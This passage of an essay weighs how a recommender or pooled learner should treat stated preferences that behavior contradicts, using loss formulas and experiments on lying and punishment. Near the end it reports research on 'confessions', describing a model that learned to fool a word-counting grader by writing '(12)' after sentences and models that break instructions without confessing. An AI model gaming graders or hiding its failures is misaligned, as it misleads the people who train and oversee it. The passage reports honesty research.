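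The rule also works only if matching behavior to words is harder for liars than for sincere people. This is true of someone who claims to love opera, because opera lovers enjoy four hours of Wagner that would be a chore for anyone pretending. Temptation reverses this. Ana would have to struggle every night to make her log match her request, while someone who doesn't care for television could produce the same log without effort, whatever his motive.

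## Weighing the losses against the manipulation blocked

The simplest alternative to the strict rule is to believe every statement. To compare the two rules, a designer needs five quantities, all about statements that behavior contradicts.

- p is the share of these statements that are lies, before anyone has adapted to the rule.
- M is the loss from believing a lie.
- S is the loss from ignoring a sincere statement.
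- C is the loss of candor per statement, meaning what the learner misses because people go quiet or start shading their requests.
- q is the share of lies the rule catches. Other liars get past it by staging their behavior or by keeping their claims within the tolerance.

### How common lies must be for the rule to win

A learner that believes everything loses M on each lie and nothing on sincere statements, so its average loss is pM. The strict rule loses S on each sincere statement and M on each lie it misses, and it pays C throughout. Its average loss is

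(1 − p)S + p(1 − q)M + C.

The strict rule wins if this is less than pM. Subtracting p(1 − q)M from both sides leaves

(1 − p)S + C < pqM,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (S + C) / (qM + S).

Suppose S is 2 and C is 0.5. Let M be 1 for a personal learner and 10 for a pooled one, where a lie affects other people too. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them for a real system. The table gives the share of contradicted statements that must be lies for the strict rule to be the better choice.

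| Learner | Rule catches every lie | Rule catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, M = 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Pooled, M = 10 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

For Ana's recommender, the rule would probably do more harm than good. Even if it caught every lie, its benefits would outweigh its harm only if more than five in six statements contradicted by behavior were lies. For wishes about habits, the share is probably under a quarter. If the rule caught only half the lies, its benefits could at most equal its harm, and only if every contradicted statement were a lie.

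In the pooled case, the rule's benefits and losses are close. If a quarter of contradicted statements are lies, the manipulation blocked outweighs the losses when the rule catches every lie, but not when it catches half. At p = 0.3, it has to catch about 63%. That may be difficult, because a large M also attracts people with the means to stage their behavior.

The threshold depends most on M, the harm each lie does. Raising M from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold from 0.83 to 0.21, while doubling S raises the pooled threshold only from 0.21 to 0.32, and doubling C raises it to 0.25. The formula contains M and q, the share of lies caught, only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. But q can't exceed 1, and M could be in the thousands for a system with millions of users. A designer should therefore ask first who gets hurt if a statement is false.

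Candor matters more in the personal case. The threshold reaches 1 once C equals qM, whatever the value of S, so even a small loss of candor rules out the policy where a lie does little harm.

### How far to move toward a doubtful statement

A learner can give Ana's words a partial weight w, with no cut-off, instead of believing her completely or ignoring her. Its estimate is then wrong by w times the gap between her words and her behavior if she is lying, and by (1 − w) times the gap if she is sincere.

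Suppose the loss grows with the square of the error, so that being two hours off is a hundred times as bad as being twelve minutes off. M and S are the losses from getting the whole gap wrong. The average loss is

pMw² + (1 − p)S(1 − w)².

This is smallest where a slight increase in w adds as much loss from lies as it removes from sincere statements, which means pMw = (1 − p)S(1 − w). Solving for w gives

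w = (1 − p)S / ((1 − p)S + pM).

With p = 0.3, the best weight is 0.82 for the personal learner and 0.32 for the pooled one. Ana's recommender would aim for about 1.35 hours instead of three. The shared speaker would treat Ben's claim of 10 as about 7.3, which would raise the average volume from 4 to 4.25. Using his claim unchanged would raise it to 4.8.

If sincere statements have any value, the best weight is zero only if every contradicted statement is a lie. The next table compares average losses at p = 0.3.

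| Policy | Personal learner | Pooled learner |
|---|---|---|
| Believe every statement | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Strict rule, catching every lie | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Strict rule, catching half | 2.05 | 3.40 |
| Best partial weight | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The last row assumes that people stay candid, since their requests still have some effect. If a partial weight reduced candor as much as the strict rule does, its losses would be 0.75 and 1.45. Both would still be lower than the strict rule's losses, but believing everyone would give the personal learner a lower loss than the partial weight.

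The best weight depends on the loss being squared. If the loss were proportional to the error, the average loss would be pMw + (1 − p)S(1 − w), which is a straight line in w, so the best weight would be either 0 or 1. At p = 0.3, pM is 3 and (1 − p)S is 1.4, so the pooled learner would ignore contradicted statements. Proportional loss fits Ana's evenings poorly because she would hardly notice the first few minutes of error, though it may suit some shared decisions.

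Designers can also lower the weight on a signal because it is noisy, without assuming that anyone is lying. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) studies recommenders that add up weighted predictions of clicks, likes and other responses. In the paper, a response is *value-faithful* if people give it more often to things they value on reflection. If nobody manipulates the system, the best weight for users is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the system's predictions. For example, if likes separate good posts from bad ones twice as well as clicks do, but predictions of likes have four times the variance, likes should get half the weight of clicks.

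Milli and colleagues applied their method to data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The resulting weights served users better than weights that ignored noise, and also reduced misinformation. In their model, the people who make the content do the manipulating, and behavior can be the easier signal for them to fake. They cite YouTube's shift from counting views toward likes and dislikes, which was meant to curb clickbait titles.

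### Whether the rule makes lies rarer

The best defense of the strict rule is that p, which we have held fixed so far, depends on how the learner treats people's statements. Once people know that a learner ignores statements their behavior contradicts, they may stop making false ones. A learner that believes everyone, or gives everyone's statements a lot of weight, may attract more lies than it faced at first.

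Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze this problem in general form. A designer wants to match each person's treatment to a true quality she can't see, such as a website's relevance to a search. She sees only a number that people can inflate. They inflate it more when it counts for more, and some are better at it than others. In the paper's main numerical example, once the designer has corrected for the average amount of inflation, her loss from giving the number a weight w is

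(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences. The second is the loss from inflation that gets through. This second term grows fast because people inflate in proportion to w, the designer multiplies that inflation by w, and the loss squares the result.

| Weight on the number | Designer's loss |
|---|---|
| 0, ignoring it | 1.00 |
| 0.59, the best weight | 0.29 |
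| 0.68, where a designer who keeps refitting to new data settles | 0.32 |
| 1, the best weight if nobody inflated | 1.00 |

The defense is therefore partly right. The designer should commit to a lower weight than she would choose from her data alone, because the low weight discourages manipulation of those data. But ignoring the number is as bad as trusting it fully. If the problem were ten times as open to manipulation, the best weight would still be about 0.16. It approaches zero only as manipulation becomes easier without limit.

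Words are about as easy to inflate as anything, so this is a good argument for giving them very low weight wherever people gain from lying. But it doesn't directly test the strict rule, because Frankel and Kartik compare only linear rules with no cut-off, and everyone in their model keeps supplying data.

Deterrence also adds less than it seems to, because the threshold formula already counts every lie the strict rule catches. A liar whom the learner ignores does no damage, so deterring her prevents no further harm. Deterrence is useful when it lets a listener believe the people who still speak, as the employer does in Jeffers and Schaefer's game. Under the strict rule, the learner never gets this benefit, because it keeps ignoring contradicted statements however rare lies become. If the designer relaxes the rule so that the learner can believe these statements, people can again gain by lying.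 The designer would then need a separate penalty, and no penalty can deter only the liars if weak-willed people show the same gap as often as liars do.

#### What happens when someone checks

In theory, checking for lies can increase lying. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) models a sender who decides in advance how often to lie, and a receiver who knows this policy and sometimes learns that a message was false. The sender lies more when detection improves, and the receiver gains nothing from detection as long as it is weak.

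An experiment in Samad and Rentschler's *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking* illustrates the theory, but its results contradict it. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The sender sees which ball is drawn and reports a color. The receiver wins $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender wins $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Without checks, the sender does best by calling a blue ball red half the time. If the sender lied more often, the receiver would do better to stop guessing red after a report of red. If a checker flags a quarter of lies, the sender can call two thirds of the blue balls red, and if it flags half, the sender can call all of them red. In each case the receiver is right two times in three, the same as if she ignored the sender and always guessed blue.

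But the 240 students who played the game didn't behave this way. Samad and Rentschler set the chance of a flag at 0, 25, 50 or 75% and found no meaningful change in lying, so the checks helped receivers only by catching lies. A flagged sender paid no fine and at worst didn't get the guess she wanted. The strict rule treats a liar in much the same way, which suggests that it may catch lies without deterring them.

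Explicit punishment did little better in *Extreme (and non-extreme) punishments in sender-receiver games with judicial error* (2023), an experiment with 102 students in Taiwan. Receivers saw an imperfect signal of the truth and could pay to punish a sender who seemed to have lied. Senders with a motive to exaggerate lied in 51% of rounds without punishment and 49% with it. The only clear drop in lying, about seven percentage points, came when the punishment could take all of a sender's earnings and the signal was wrong just 5% of the time.

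This was partly because receivers were reluctant to punish. They punished a quarter of apparent lies when the penalty was mild, but only 3 to 5% when it was extreme. A recommender that applied the penalty automatically might deter more lies, but it would also make many more mistakes. Receivers punished truthful senders 14 times. Seven of those senders had a reason to lie in the next round, and six of them lied. Seven people are too few to establish much, but the strict rule would punish every sincere person with a large gap between words and behavior, just as the receivers punished these few.

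#### Who goes on talking

A penalty may also change what people say without making them more truthful. Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017), in *Evasive Lying in Strategic Communication*, had 282 people play advisers and investors. The adviser sometimes learned whether an investment was good or bad, and always earned more if the investor bought. In some sessions, an adviser who lied about the investment paid a fine if the investor then bought. The fine made advisers who knew the answer more truthful when they could only say "good" or "bad". When they could also pretend not to know, many did that instead, and the gain in truth-telling disappeared.

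Ana's recommender can't stop people from being vague or saying nothing. Suppose 60 of every 100 contradicted statements are lies, and the strict rule leads people to withhold a quarter of the lies and half of the sincere statements. That leaves 45 lies and 20 sincere statements, so the share of lies rises from 60% to 69%. A designer who looked only at the remaining statements would think her suspicion had been justified.

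Tax audits are a rough parallel outside the laboratory. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) finds that face-to-face audits generally make people much more compliant afterwards, while cheaper audits by mail sometimes make them less so. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) examines mail audits of people claiming an American tax credit for low-paid workers. Many lost the credit because they didn't reply or didn't send enough evidence, which doesn't prove that their claims were false. In later years, they were less likely than similar people to claim the credit or even file a return.

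Some of those who stopped claiming were probably not entitled to the money, so part of the drop may be successful deterrence. But the strict rule is more like an audit by mail than a conversation with an inspector, and it is cruder than either because it gives the person no chance to explain the discrepancy.

### Milder rules

Several milder rules would keep some of the protection at a lower cost, and a designer can combine them.

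| Rule | What it blocks | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Partial weight on every statement | Part of the effect of each lie | Part of each sincere request, and protection against liars who exaggerate to offset the weight |
| Strictness for pooled learners only | Lies that would affect other people, unless liars stage their behavior | Sincere people's influence on shared outcomes |
| Treating an admitted lapse as information | Nothing by itself, though it helps to identify sincere people | Accuracy, if liars learn to copy the admission |
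| Letting people back a statement with a commitment | Lies by people who won't pay for them | Some influence for sincere people who are unsure of themselves |

#### Strictness only where others pay

Limiting the strict rule to pooled learners removes its worst effect, because Ana's own recommender would again act on what she asks for. It also removes a conflict of interest, since a company that earns more when Ana watches more has a motive to decide that she doesn't mean it when she asks for less. Conitzer and colleagues warn that developers who "correct" human feedback for behavioral quirks could abuse this power to remove feedback they find inconvenient.

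In the pooled case, a partial weight still has a lower squared loss (0.95 against 1.90), and using a median may make both unnecessary. Strictness makes most sense for a shared system where lies are common, behavior is hard to stage, and the designer must accept or reject each claim in full.

Many systems use a person's statements to shape both her own results and other people's, but they can weigh those statements differently for each purpose. When someone hides a post, the system can follow her request fully in her own feed and give it very little weight in everyone else's.

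#### An admitted lapse as information

When Ana admits that she watches three hours, a learner can treat the admission as information about her request instead of a contradiction of it. If the admission raises the probability that she is sincere from 75% to about 88%, as in the earlier example, the best partial weight rises from 0.86 to 0.94 for a personal learner and from 0.38 to 0.60 for a pooled one. The pooled learner's larger increase is less dependable because liars have more reason to copy the admission in that case.

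The admission can also help the recommender choose what to change. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the effect of features such as autoplay and enforced breaks depends on the content. If Ana adds that she loses control when she watches series late at night, the recommender can turn off autoplay for series after 10 p.m. without changing how it handles films.

AI developers face a related problem with language models. Training that rewards a model for answers that look good can teach it to take shortcuts and hide them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to separate the two rewards:

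1. The model answers the user, and training rewards the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A further instruction asks the model for a "confession", which lists what the answer was supposed to do, whether it complied, and where the model was uncertain.
3. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

If a model cheats on a test and reports it, it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the report. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect a reward and keep what he gained.

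OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. In another experiment, a weaker model that was bad at counting words graded the answers. The model in training learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. The same grader also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

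Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing expected rewards. If an honest attempt at a hard programming problem passes 10% of the time and a trick passes 50%, the trick earns more reward on average. But the model can easily show how the trick worked. If the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time and a false denial only half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a denial. This argument would weaken if a model became good at predicting which denials a grader would accept.

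Similarly, admitting a lapse should never reduce the help Ana gets, but the parallel is limited. A grader can check a confession against the model's answer, and a recommender can check Ana's account of her hours against the log, but neither check can establish that she wants one hour. Confessions also reveal bad behavior without preventing it, and most of the failures to confess came from genuine confusion. People who misjudge their own screen time would likewise leave things out of an honest admission.

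#### Letting people back what they say

A learner could also let Ana show that she means her request, for example by putting down a deposit that she loses if she watches more than an hour. But this would cost the most for the people who most need help. If the deposit is $10 a night, someone who expects to fail on two nights in ten expects to lose an average of $2 a night, while someone who expects to fail on eight expects to lose $8.

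Making the offer optional reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 30% of statements are lies, and 30% of sincere people and 5% of liars would accept the deposit. Among those who accept, the share of liars falls to about 7%, and the best weight for a pooled learner rises from 0.32 to 0.74. Among those who decline, the share rises to 37% and the weight falls to 0.26. The fall is small because most sincere people decline too. A personal learner would still give decliners a weight of 0.77, so it could reasonably ignore the refusal.

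A promise is less of a burden than a deposit. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, found in an experiment that an oath of honesty greatly increased truth-telling, and that people who broke it tended to be ambiguous rather than tell a blatant lie. If the same is true of a recommender's users, it should ask Ana for a number, because "a bit less television" is vague enough to be evasive without being a clear lie. It should also ask her to promise that one hour is what she wants, which she can do honestly even if she expects to watch three.
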